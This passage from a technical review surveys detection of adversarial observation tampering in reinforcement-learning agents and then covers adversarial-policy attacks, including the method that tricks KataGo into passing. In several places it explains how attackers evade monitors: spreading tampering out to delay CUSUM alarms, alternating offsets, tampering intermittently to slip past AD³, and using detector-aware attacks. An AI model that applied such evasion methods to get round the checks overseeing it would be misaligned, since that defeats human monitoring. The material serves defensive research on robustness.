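| Limit $h$ | Steps between false alarms | Steps to flag a shift of 1 | Steps with a single-step threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 25 |
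| 5 | 940 | 10 | 52 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 | 110 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 500 |

Each increase of 1 in the limit adds about two steps of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. With a limit of 4, a simulated walker that acts 125 times a second would have a false alarm every 2.7 seconds. Raising the limit to about 11.2 would reduce false alarms to one an hour, and the detector would still flag the shift in 23 steps, less than a fifth of a second.

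CUSUM is less suited to detecting brief attacks. A single score of 3 raises the total by 2.5, but the next few clean steps bring it back down. An attacker who knows the rule can also delay detection by spreading out the tampering. If the average shift is only 0.5, the total has no upward trend and takes about 27 steps to reach a limit of 4, instead of eight.

The false-alarm figures are optimistic for learned models, whose errors tend to come in runs. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these errors typically rise later in a sequence, especially near physical contacts, so a reported detection may reflect only this background trend. CUSUM would add up a run of these errors as if it were an attack. Comparing each score with clean scores from the same stage of the task would remove any trend they share.

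The 2026 paper proposes a different score, which compares how well two fitted models support a transition and the same transition in reverse. The paper covers corrupted observations, faulty actions and changed dynamics.

### Looking at longer stretches

A one-step residual can miss a nearly constant offset that may be obvious in the average reading over a whole episode. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) detects anomalies using only this average and a similarity score that falls as the data moves away from a summary of the training data. The paper reports an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines, with roughly 600 times less computation. It concludes that many kinds of anomaly leave traces in a few simple statistics. That may hold for accidental faults, but it is risky to assume it holds for an attacker, who could alternate positive and negative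 offsets to keep the average normal.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis and colleagues focus on disturbances correlated over time, so that each step's error resembles the last. Their detector, DEXTER, extracts features from a window of observations and passes them to isolation forests, which measure how few random splits separate a data point from the rest. They claim that it outperforms both existing detectors for reinforcement learning and statistical tests for sudden changes in a series.

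These detectors supply only an alarm. The system's designer still has to decide what the agent does next.

### Detecting tampering and repairing the observation

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) give the agent a repaired observation after each alarm. Their system has two separate variational autoencoders with the same architecture, built from gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry information forward from earlier observations. The encoder compresses the sequence into a probability distribution over a short vector, and the decoder reconstructs the observation from a random sample of that distribution.

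The first network, the detector, learns to reproduce normal observation sequences. It raises an alarm if any single number in the current observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. Checking each number separately helps when a robot has many sensors, because an error of 0.15 in one of the humanoid's 376 readings would add only 0.00006 to a mean squared error.

The second network, the denoiser, learns to turn tampered observations back into true ones, without any change to the policy. Training it requires examples of both, but attacking a physical robot to collect them could damage the robot. Xiong and colleagues instead recorded normal runs and applied attacks to the recordings. They used 10,000 runs of 1,000 observations each for the three simpler robots and 20,000 for the other two.

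They tested four attacks:

- The opposite attack changes the policy's action as much as possible.
- The Q-function attack looks for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest estimated value.
- The optimal attack is a learned attacker of the kind that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021.
- The enchanting attack plans a harmful sequence of actions, then perturbs the observations to make the policy follow it.

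Each attack occurred only when the agent's estimated future reward was low, such as when the robot was about to fall. The denoiser trained on only the opposite and Q-function attacks, so the other two tested whether it could generalise.

The table compares the defence with Zhang and colleagues' method, which alternates between training the policy and training an attacker. The defended policies here use PPO, an algorithm that learns a probability distribution over actions. The last three columns show the lowest average reward under any of the four attacks.

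| Task | No attack, alternating training | No attack, detect and denoise | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, alternating training | Attacked, detect and denoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,220 | 3,201 | 217 | 1,761 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 3,819 | 3,980 | −38 | 1,430 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,294 | 7,634 | 274 | 4,617 | 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,313 | 5,538 | −351 | 3,765 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 4,108 | 4,429 | 396 | 2,719 | 1,695 |

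Detecting and denoising recovered much of the reward lost to attacks, and it usually lost less reward than alternating training when there was no attack. But with PPO policies, its worst-case result was better than that of alternating training only in Hopper. Xiong and colleagues describe the methods as comparable because their defence had the better worst-case result in five of ten comparisons, although four of those five used TD3 policies. The PPO results are the fairer comparison because alternating training also trains PPO policies.

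The detector was at least 95% accurate on clean observations and usually missed less than 4% of tampered ones. Its lowest F1 score was 0.82, for Hopper under the opposite attack. It missed no attacks in that case, which implies that about 30% of its alarms were false. As with action suggestion, false alarms do the agent little harm. However, Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold to keep missed attacks close to zero, which requires tampered data. A real defender might have to set it without knowing which attack to expect.

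They also tested attackers who knew about both networks. In the worst case, the defended agent's reward fell by a further 28%. Yet in 23 of the 40 combinations of task, algorithm and attack, the agent earned more than it had against the original attacks. A competent attacker could always return to the original attack, so these results suggest poorly optimised attacks more than a strong defence.

The paper also describes this attack inconsistently. In the main text, the attacker reduces the gap between the observation and its reconstruction, which is correct. In the appendix's formulas, the attacker increases the gap between the true observation and the reconstruction of the tampered one. Because the true and tampered observations are close together, following the appendix would tend to trigger the detector.

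### Watching the actions

After visual foresight failed against universal perturbations in several of their experiments, Tekgul and Marchal proposed a detector that ignores the frames and examines only the victim agent's actions. Their Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD³) relies on patterns in the agent's normal play, such as how often it moves up again after moving up.

AD³ records 12 clean episodes and estimates the probability of each action given the previous one. During play, it estimates the same probabilities for the current episode and computes the KL divergence between the two sets. For example, if the agent normally follows "up" with up, down and stay with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but the proportions in the current episode are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence of the current distribution from the normal one is 0.42. AD³ sets a threshold using another 24 clean episodes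 and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds it persistently enough within a time window.

The current table is unreliable at first because it contains few actions. AD³ therefore ignores the first 400 steps in Pong, or about 27 seconds of play, and then uses a window of 200 steps. Tekgul and Marchal tested AD³ on three agents per game against five attacks with a budget of 0.01.

| Game | Precision | Recall | Weakest result |
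|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.0 in all 15 tests | 1.0 in all 15 tests | None below 1.0 |
| Freeway | 1.0 in all 15 tests | 0.5–1.0 | Half the attacks missed for the PPO agent under one attack |
| Breakout | 0.2–1.0 | 0.2–1.0 | Precision and recall of 0.2 for the DQN agent under the averaged-gradient universal attack |

Attacks were harder to detect in Freeway because some changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions. In Breakout, an attacked agent could lose within 112 steps, before AD³ had enough data.

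These figures come from ten episodes per test. A detector that catches 74% of attacked episodes on average would still catch all ten in about 5% of tests. Tekgul and Marchal also chose the settings that gave the best F1 score in each game, so new attacks might be harder to detect.

AD³ assumes that the attacker tampers throughout the episode. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by tampering less often, which would do less damage, or by using a few perturbations to lure the agent into a particular state.

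They suggest suspending the game after an alarm. In Pong, this reduced the agent's losing rate to zero at a budget of 0.02, while agents trained with the robust SA-MDP method lost at least 90% of their attacked games. But they counted every suspended game as not lost, so a detector that always raised an alarm would also have achieved zero. Suspension also lets an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working do so by triggering the alarm on purpose.

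### Using reward as a warning

Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, infer tampering from the agent's rewards. Their agent has two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks, and a master policy that chooses between them. The master's only input is the advantage, which is the return an action produced minus the return the sub-policy predicted. If the normal sub-policy predicts 10 but keeps getting 4, its advantage of −6 indicates that something has changed, and the master can switch to the sub-policy that has learned to act under attack.

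*The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018) points out that even an attacker who shows a plausible sequence of states would affect the advantage, so the master may notice. The other detectors lack this strength. In the three-state example of the SA-MDP, the deception could likewise be detected from the rewards, though not by any test on observations and actions. Using rewards this way works only if the attacker cannot falsify them. A drop in reward may also have a cause other than an attack, such as a worn motor or a harder course.

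Havens and colleagues designed the method for an agent that faces intermittent attacks while it is still learning. They report that the agent learned with significantly less bias than existing methods, even under heavy attacks. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, noted that the experiments seemed to corrupt the actual state, although the paper's definition allows the attacker to change only the observation. If so, the results are weaker evidence about observation perturbations than Havens and colleagues suggest.

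### Does the alarm come in time?

An alarm can prevent an accident only if the agent still has time to respond and a safe way to do so. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can you trust your Agent?* with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. They then made the box larger, heavier, spherical or mobile, or placed it near the edge of the table, and ran 100 episodes of each variant. They counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

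Their fallback was to stop the arm. To find out when this would have worked, they replayed each of the 198 episodes that ended in an accident repeatedly, stopping the arm earlier each time. The fallback could have prevented 151 of the accidents, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box.

PEDM distinguished the altered environments from the normal one well, with an average AUC of 0.90. When the group counted an alarm as a true positive only if it came early enough to prevent an accident, PEDM's average true positive rate was 65% and its false positive rate was 81%. For the heavy box, it gave a useful warning in only 43% of cases, partly because the extra weight had little effect until the robot touched the box.

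The 81% comes from episodes in altered environments, so it is not a false-alarm rate for normal operation. Many of the alarms probably detected a real change that happened to be harmless. The threshold also contributed, because the group set it so that 1% of clean steps would exceed it. If these false alarms were independent, about 39% of clean 50-step episodes would contain at least one.

Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an arm beside a table, but a walking robot that switches off its motors falls over. A more active fallback needs observations, and under an attack it would receive the same false ones as the original policy unless it had a separate sensor or a denoiser. How early the robot must switch to its fallback also depends on the danger. On average, the arm had to stop about 10 steps before the accident when the box started near the edge and about 20 when the box was moving.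 A CUSUM detector with a limit of 8 takes about 16 steps to flag a shift of one standard deviation, so the shift would have to begin at least 26 steps before an average accident near the edge and 36 before one with the moving box.

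## How far can reported detection rates be trusted?

Published detection rates for tampered observations range from below 1% to 100%, in large part because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Environment | Attack and budget | Steps attacked | What counts as a positive | False positive rate | Did the attacker know of the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Five Atari games | FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ budget 0.003 | Half | A frame on which the attack changed the action | Varies along a precision-recall curve | No |
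| Tekgul and Marchal (AD³) | Three Atari games | Five attacks, budget 0.01 | All | A whole attacked episode | Not fixed; they report precision | No |
| Hickling and colleagues | Simulated drone | BIM on depth images | Half of the test set | Any attacked observation | Merged into one accuracy figure | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | Five MuJoCo robots | Four attacks, two of them unseen in training | Those with low estimated future reward | Any tampered observation | At most 5% | In a separate test |
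| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | Seven Atari games | Six attacks, from FGSM to Carlini-Wagner | Clean and attacked states scored separately | Any tampered observation | 1% | In a separate test |
| He and colleagues | Three Atari games | FGSM, a learned attacker and others | Only tampered observations tested | Any tampered observation | None given | No |

The same detector can have very different recall depending on what is counted. Suppose an attacker tampers with 1,000 frames and changes the agent's action on 600 of them. A detector flags 570 of those 600 and 150 of the other 400. Lin and colleagues count only the frames where the action changed, which gives a recall of 95%. Counting every tampered frame gives 72%. If the frames come from ten episodes and one alarm is enough to flag an episode, recall per episode could be 100%.

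Even within one protocol, which of two detectors catches more can change from game to game, so studies that each used a single game could reach opposite conclusions. In River Raid, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's first-order test caught 99% of the frames tampered with using FGSM, and the odds-ratio test caught 68%. In Robotank, the first-order test caught 41% and the odds-ratio test caught 91%.

A shared benchmark would help. When Danesh and Fern built theirs in 2021, they noted that reinforcement learning had no established benchmarks even for detecting changed dynamics. But the anomalies in a shared benchmark also have to be hard enough to detect. Aljaafari and colleagues succeeded with two simple statistics, which suggests that a high score on the standard suites may mostly reflect how easy the anomalies are to find.

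### What happened to detectors for images

These problems appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, compared ten detectors from seven papers under the same conditions. Many missed adversarial images even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use. Carlini and Wagner then wrote a loss function for each detector that an attacker could minimise to evade it, and broke all ten. The detectors relied on properties that researchers believed all adversarial images shared, but the new attacks produced images without them.

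Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict standard that requires the attack to come after the defence is completely specified, with a new attack after any change to the defence. The paper compares this final attack to the held-out data used to test a finished model. It also recommends using the best attack for each image instead of the best attack on average. If a detector catches 90% of the images from each of two attacks but misses different images each time, an attacker who can choose between them can evade it on 20% of images.

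In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, although the designers of all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning to each defence. A designer's own adaptive test therefore gives an upper limit on the detection rate, because someone else may find a better attack. This applies to the curvature test, whose designers built the detector-aware attacks that lowered its detection rates.

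### A strong detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

Let $f$ be a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. From $f$, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Given a possibly tampered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

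1. It runs $f$ on $\hat x$ and returns the label if $f$ gives one.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, it searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns that image's label.

If the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is in range and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other image $x'$ first, but

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

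so $x'$ is close enough to $x$ that $f$ must label it correctly if it accepts it. The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector at $\epsilon$ if it rejects every image within $\epsilon/2$ of one it labels differently.

The search in step 2 is far too slow for practical use, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that data is what limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, training on attacked images already produces classifiers that resist attack on every training image and fail only on new ones. Nobody has proved that slow computation at test time can't make classifiers more robust, so the theorem does not refute a detector's claims. It shows that if those claims are true, a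 slow robust classifier must also exist.

To apply it, Tramèr used a bound on the detector's error under attack:

$$\text{error with detection} \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + \text{ordinary error}$$

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of tampered images that the detector misses. Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector had an FPR of at most 20%, an FNR of at most 19% and an ordinary error of 5% on CIFAR-10, for $L_2$ attacks of size 4. The error is then at most 44%, which implies a classifier that is at least 56% accurate under attacks of size 2. The best known classifier managed 10%. Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, and most of the 14 had faced only non-adaptive attacks.

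Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. The claim for the odds-ratio test, at least 66% at 8/255, was plausible given that the best classifier reached 79% at 4/255, but a feature-matching attack broke the test.

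### Does the argument carry over to policies?

For a detector that sees one observation at a time, the proof carries over almost unchanged. The correct label becomes the action the policy would take on the true observation, so a robust detector implies a policy whose action stays the same under perturbations half as large. The practical check is harder to carry out because an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed $\epsilon$ to halve, and studies of robust policies usually report total reward, which can't be compared directly with accuracy on single frames.

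If a detector uses history, its input is a whole sequence of observations and actions. The theorem works for any distance between sequences that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the largest change to any frame. But it also assumes that the detector accepts the true input, which may not hold here. By the time of the alarm, the agent may have made several bad moves, and the true frames show their results, such as a paddle far from the ball. A detector calibrated on normal play might reject this true sequence too. AD³ probably would, because it looks only at the actions. The search could then end without finding the true sequence, so a detector of this kind can succeed without implying a robust policy.

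If the history includes frames from before the attack began, an agent in a predictable game can use them to detect a false frame and replace it, as in visual foresight. Because this trusted history makes detection and recovery easier, the robustness of single-image classifiers is not a reliable guide to how well such an agent can do either.

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a longer history is enough to detect an attacker who sits between the agent and the environment. If the agent has an information advantage over the attacker, the paper's test detects the attack with high probability and few false alarms as time goes to infinity. With a small modification, the guarantee also covers attacks that switch on and off. In the three-state example, by contrast, an agent that starts in S1, keeps seeing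 S2 and receives no reward signal gets no useful evidence however long it waits. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only in the limit, so detection may come too late for an agent that can lose a game of Breakout within 112 steps.

### False frames that look real

All these arguments depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. One of the MNIST results that Tramèr examined used a perturbation budget larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often substitute a genuine image of another digit, which no detector could recognise as false from the image alone.

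The same can happen in a game. Misplacing a four-pixel ball by its own width, as in the earlier example, produces an $L_2$ change of 1.4, while an attack that changes every pixel of one frame by 15/255 produces a change of 4.9. The first change is much smaller, but the result is an ordinary frame with the ball in the wrong place.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that recent defences looked strong because norm-bounded attacks rarely change what an image means. The study tested five defences against its own attack, which creates false frames consistent with what came before. Three defences used robust training, including Zhang and colleagues' 2020 method, and two, including Sun and Zheng's, used diffusion models to recover the true frame. In Freeway, Sun and Zheng's agent scored 29.0 under a PGD attack with a budget of 15/255, but 10.6 under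 the more harmful version of the new attack.

The table gives the best score among the five defended agents in each environment. When every frame was false, each agent's score is the lower of its scores under the two versions.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no attack | Best defended agent, every frame false | Best defended agent, up to a quarter of frames false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −9.2 |
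| Freeway | 34.1 | 20.2 | 31.0 |
| Bank Heist | 680 | 0 | 80 |
| Road Runner | 13,500 | 260 | 4,300 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −302 | 65.4 |
| AirSim driving | 40.3 | 6.2 | 22.8 |

The paper claims reward losses of more than 50% in various environments, which is true of most of these results, but the best defended Freeway agent lost only 41%. The last column covers only the version of the attack that showed the agent true frames between the false ones. Some results for the other version are also labelled as attacks on 25% of steps, but that version kept showing false frames between the attacked steps to keep the agent's observations consistent. "Share of steps attacked" therefore means different things even within one study.

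The evidence that these frames escape detection is weaker than the evidence that they do harm. The study tested two detectors in Freeway that measure how much the image changes from one frame to the next, one of them a CUSUM test. Both missed the new attack, but they also missed an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 and a one-degree rotation of the whole screen. The study reports each result only as "detected" or "undetected", with no false positive rate, so the detectors' thresholds may have been too high.

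Another test used a classifier trained to recognise images made by diffusion models. It flagged 98% of ordinary generated frames in Pong and 95% in Freeway, but only 3% to 5% of the attack's frames, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. A high detection rate on false images from one source can therefore be almost useless for predicting the rate on images from another, even when both sources use the same kind of model.

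### What a 1% false positive rate means in practice

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set their threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a clean run, so the rate on a new run may differ. With 2,000 independent clean frames, the standard error of a 1% rate is about 0.2 percentage points. But neighbouring frames are similar, and if every 20 consecutive frames carry only as much information as one independent frame, the standard error is about 1 point. A true rate of 2% or 3% would then be hard to rule out. At 3%, an Atari agent would have 27 false alarms a minute, compared with nine at 1%.

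The same problem affects the true positive rate. A thousand tampered frames from two episodes are much weaker evidence than a thousand from 200 episodes. Splitting the data by frame also puts near-duplicates in both the calibration and test sets, which makes a detector look more reliable than it is.

Randomness in the environment also makes calibration harder. Suppose an enemy appears without warning about once every 200 steps, in a game that runs at 15 steps per second. A detector that flags each appearance produces 4.5 false alarms a minute from this cause alone, but one that tolerates them lets an attacker show a fake enemy at a critical moment. If the attacker does this often, the unusual number of enemies will eventually reveal the attack, but a single fake enemy looks like a real one. Detection rates from nearly deterministic games are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector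 works where surprises are normal.

### What false alarms cost

In the earlier example with one tampered frame in 1,000, only 95 of the 1,094 alarms were real, but the detector is still worth having if each real alarm prevents more than about 10.5 times the harm that a false alarm causes. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) builds this trade-off into the detector's training. The attacker falsifies the travel times reported for roads, and the defender learns when to raise an alarm. The defender's reward falls with the number of vehicles still on the road and with a fixed penalty for each false alarm. The best alarm policy therefore depends on the size of that penalty, which a detection rate doesn't include.

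An example from network security suggests how much detection errors can hurt an agent's performance. In *The MAL Simulator* (2026), an agent defends a simulated computer network by responding to alerts. No one tampers with its observations, but alerts can be wrong. A rule-based defender averaged −6,147 with perfect alerts and −61,653 when the false positive and false negative rates were both 1%. Doing nothing scored about −81,000 in both cases, so the errors removed about three-quarters of the defender's benefit. A learned defender trained on faulty alerts did little better, at −60,355. The experiment changed both error rates together, so it does not show how much of the loss came from false alarms.

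### What a convincing evaluation would report

A convincing evaluation would set the threshold on one group of clean episodes and measure false alarms on another. It would include rare but legitimate events and report false alarms per hour and per episode as well as per frame. It would also report the true positive rate both for all tampered frames and for those that changed the agent's action, with uncertainty calculated over episodes.

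The attacks should be designed after the detector is final, preferably by people who did not work on it. They should include perturbations within a stated norm budget, so that others can apply Tramèr's check, and realistic false frames with no such budget. The attacker should be free to choose when to attack and how much damage to give up for stealth, without the 10% limit that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen set.

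The most useful single result would be the largest loss of reward an attacker can cause before the first alarm, at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. Tekgul and Marchal's losing rate for Pong agents protected by AD³ is close to this, but it leaves out false alarms and adaptive attackers.

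## How do adversarial policies defeat an agent without touching its observations?

Many attackers cannot write to an agent's sensors or memory. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels of its camera image. A trader can send orders that appear in a rival's market data but cannot alter anyone else's orders. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) showed that an attacker limited to actions like these can make a well-trained agent act badly and fail, even though the agent's observations stay accurate.

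### One player learns while the other stays frozen

The setting is a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on the actions of both players. The attacker controls one player, the adversary, and the victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. From the adversary's side, the victim is then just another part of the environment. If the adversary takes action $a_\alpha$ in state $s$, the probability of reaching $s'$ is

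$$T_\alpha(s'|s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu|s)\,T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

As in the SA-MDP, the attacker therefore faces an ordinary MDP, which it can solve with reinforcement learning. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) illustrates the advantage of facing a fixed victim with rock-paper-scissors. Against a victim that always plays rock, an adversary soon learns to play paper and wins every game, but it loses every game if the victim later switches to scissors.

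The adversary here changes the true state through its own actions instead of showing the victim a false one, and only physics and the rules of the game limit what it can do.

Gleave and colleagues' attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes but never sees its weights or activations. They justify assuming a frozen victim by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it, so that no new faults appear. An attacker with more access learns faster. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues let adversaries in a simulated football game observe the victim's internal activations. The best of these did as well after 5 million training steps as an adversary without that access did after 50 million.

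### Winning without standing up

The victims came from a set of MuJoCo policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. Each had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps by self-play, in this case against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. A player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

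- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker tries to stop it.
- In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another guards the goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants has the same aim, but with four-legged bodies.

Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and received a reward only for winning. The training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

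In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did.

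The 86% comes from the best of five training runs, so it shows what an attacker can achieve by training several times, and a typical run may do worse. When Bui and colleagues ran the same attack on the same games, it won less often. The table compares the win rates they measured for this attack with those of their own method, which trains a second network to predict the victim's next action and gives that prediction to the adversary.

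| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues' attack | Bui and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 3% |

The Sumo figures leave out draws, which are common because a victim can often draw by dropping to the ground before any contact. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rules so that such a fall counted as a loss. Gleave and colleagues' attack won or drew 61% of the Sumo Humans games run by Bui and colleagues.

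Neither attack won often in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues had expected this, because an adversary there controls only 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans. Their hypothesis resembles the linear argument for pixel attacks, that small effects add up over many inputs. But ants and humanoids also differ in how easily they fall. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) provides a cleaner comparison. In Simple Push, a game about reaching a hidden target, the attack found no adversarial policy until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for sending one of 50 meaningless tokens. The channel gave the adversary more of the victim's inputs to control but did not otherwise change how the game worked.

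### What happens when the victim cannot see its opponent?

An adversary lying on the floor might win just by getting in the way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues masked the victim by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a constant value typical of the start of a game. They changed nothing else about the victim or the adversary. The table shows how often the victim, the runner, won in You Shall Not Pass.

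| Victim | Against the normal opponent | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Masked | 22% | 99% |

The harm must come from the victim's response to the adversary's position rather than from physical obstruction, because the masked runner meets the same adversary and almost always gets past. The other games showed a similar trend, though less clearly.

Masking protects the victim with a false observation, whereas false observations usually cause failure. The constant reading of the opponent's position is wrong for most of the game, but the victim falls when it gets the accurate one. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more information, since it could ignore what it did not need. The victim's network had learned to use the opponent's position, which helps against normal opponents but lets an adversary exploit it. Masking is therefore a poor defence,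 and the masked runner won only 22% of its games against a normal opponent.

The experiment shows which part of the observation the attack works through, but not which joints matter or whether the victim fails because the positions are unfamiliar.

### How unusual are the victim's internal states?

To study unfamiliarity, Gleave and colleagues recorded the activations of the victim's policy network over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They joined the outputs of two layers into a vector $z$ of 128 numbers, then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors from games against one normal opponent:

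$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(z;\,\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Each of the 20 components is a bell-shaped cluster with centre $\mu_k$, shape $\Sigma_k$ and weight $w_k$. A vector's likelihood is high near a heavily weighted cluster and low far from every cluster. Gleave and colleagues chose 20 components after comparing models with 5 to 80, partly by how well each fitted data held back from training.

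The victim's activations were least likely when it played the adversary, and only slightly more likely when its opponent moved at random. Activations against other normal opponents were almost as likely as those from held-out games against the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those against the random opponent. A low likelihood may therefore just mean that the victim is facing a competent opponent with a different style.

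It is also hard to tell whether the unusual activations cause the victim to fall or result from the fall. The activations depend on the victim's own joints as well as its opponent's, so a victim that has started to fall will produce unusual activations whatever made it fall. Falling cannot fully explain them, though, because the random opponent also produced activations with low likelihoods in games that the victim nearly always won.

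Gleave and colleagues also used t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. For one Kick and Defend victim, the map clearly separated the activations under the adversary, the random opponent and a normal opponent, with those under the adversary the most widely scattered. This is weaker evidence than the mixture model, because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably and they chose the setting that produced the clearest picture. In Bui and colleagues' maps, adversaries trained with different methods pushed the same victim's activations into different regions, which suggests that a victim can have several separate weaknesses.

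### Unfamiliar opponents that lose

Unfamiliar behavior alone is not enough to defeat the victim. Gleave and colleagues tested one opponent that took random actions and another that exerted no control over its body, and both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo. In You Shall Not Pass, the trained adversary ends up on the ground just as the limp opponent does, but it wins 86% of the time because of the particular way it lies there.

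The exception was Kick and Defend, where the two untrained opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games. The rules may explain much of this, since a goalkeeper who stays near the goal wins whenever the kicker fails to score.

Being off-distribution is therefore not enough to cause failure. Training selects, from the states the adversary can reach, those that the victim handles badly. The likelihoods were nearly the same for the random opponent and the adversary, so they do not reflect this selection well, and an alarm based on them would also go off for harmless opponents.

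### Tricking a Go program into passing

The humanoid victims were far from perfect players, so limited skill might explain their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then examines possible continuations. They first attacked the network without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Both players see the whole board, so there is no hidden state to misreport.

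A game of Go ends when both players pass. Before counting territory, human players remove stones that could not have escaped capture. The computer rules KataGo was trained on leave those stones on the board, and an empty region counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary took one corner and scattered weak stones through the rest of the board. KataGo could have captured them, but it passed. The adversary passed too, and won because its stray stones kept KataGo's territory from counting.

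KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its final move, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86.

A neural network could judge the position correctly, since the adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged these games because they differ so much from the self-play games it trained on, but they did not measure the difference with anything like the mixture model. Their tests with crude opponents support part of this explanation. An earlier version of KataGo, about a quarter of the way through its training and playing without search, lost every game to opponents that played random moves or random moves near the edge. Against the final version, the best of the crude opponents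 won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of the bonus points White receives for moving second. Unfamiliar play alone could thus beat a less trained network, but reliably beating the final version took a trained adversary.

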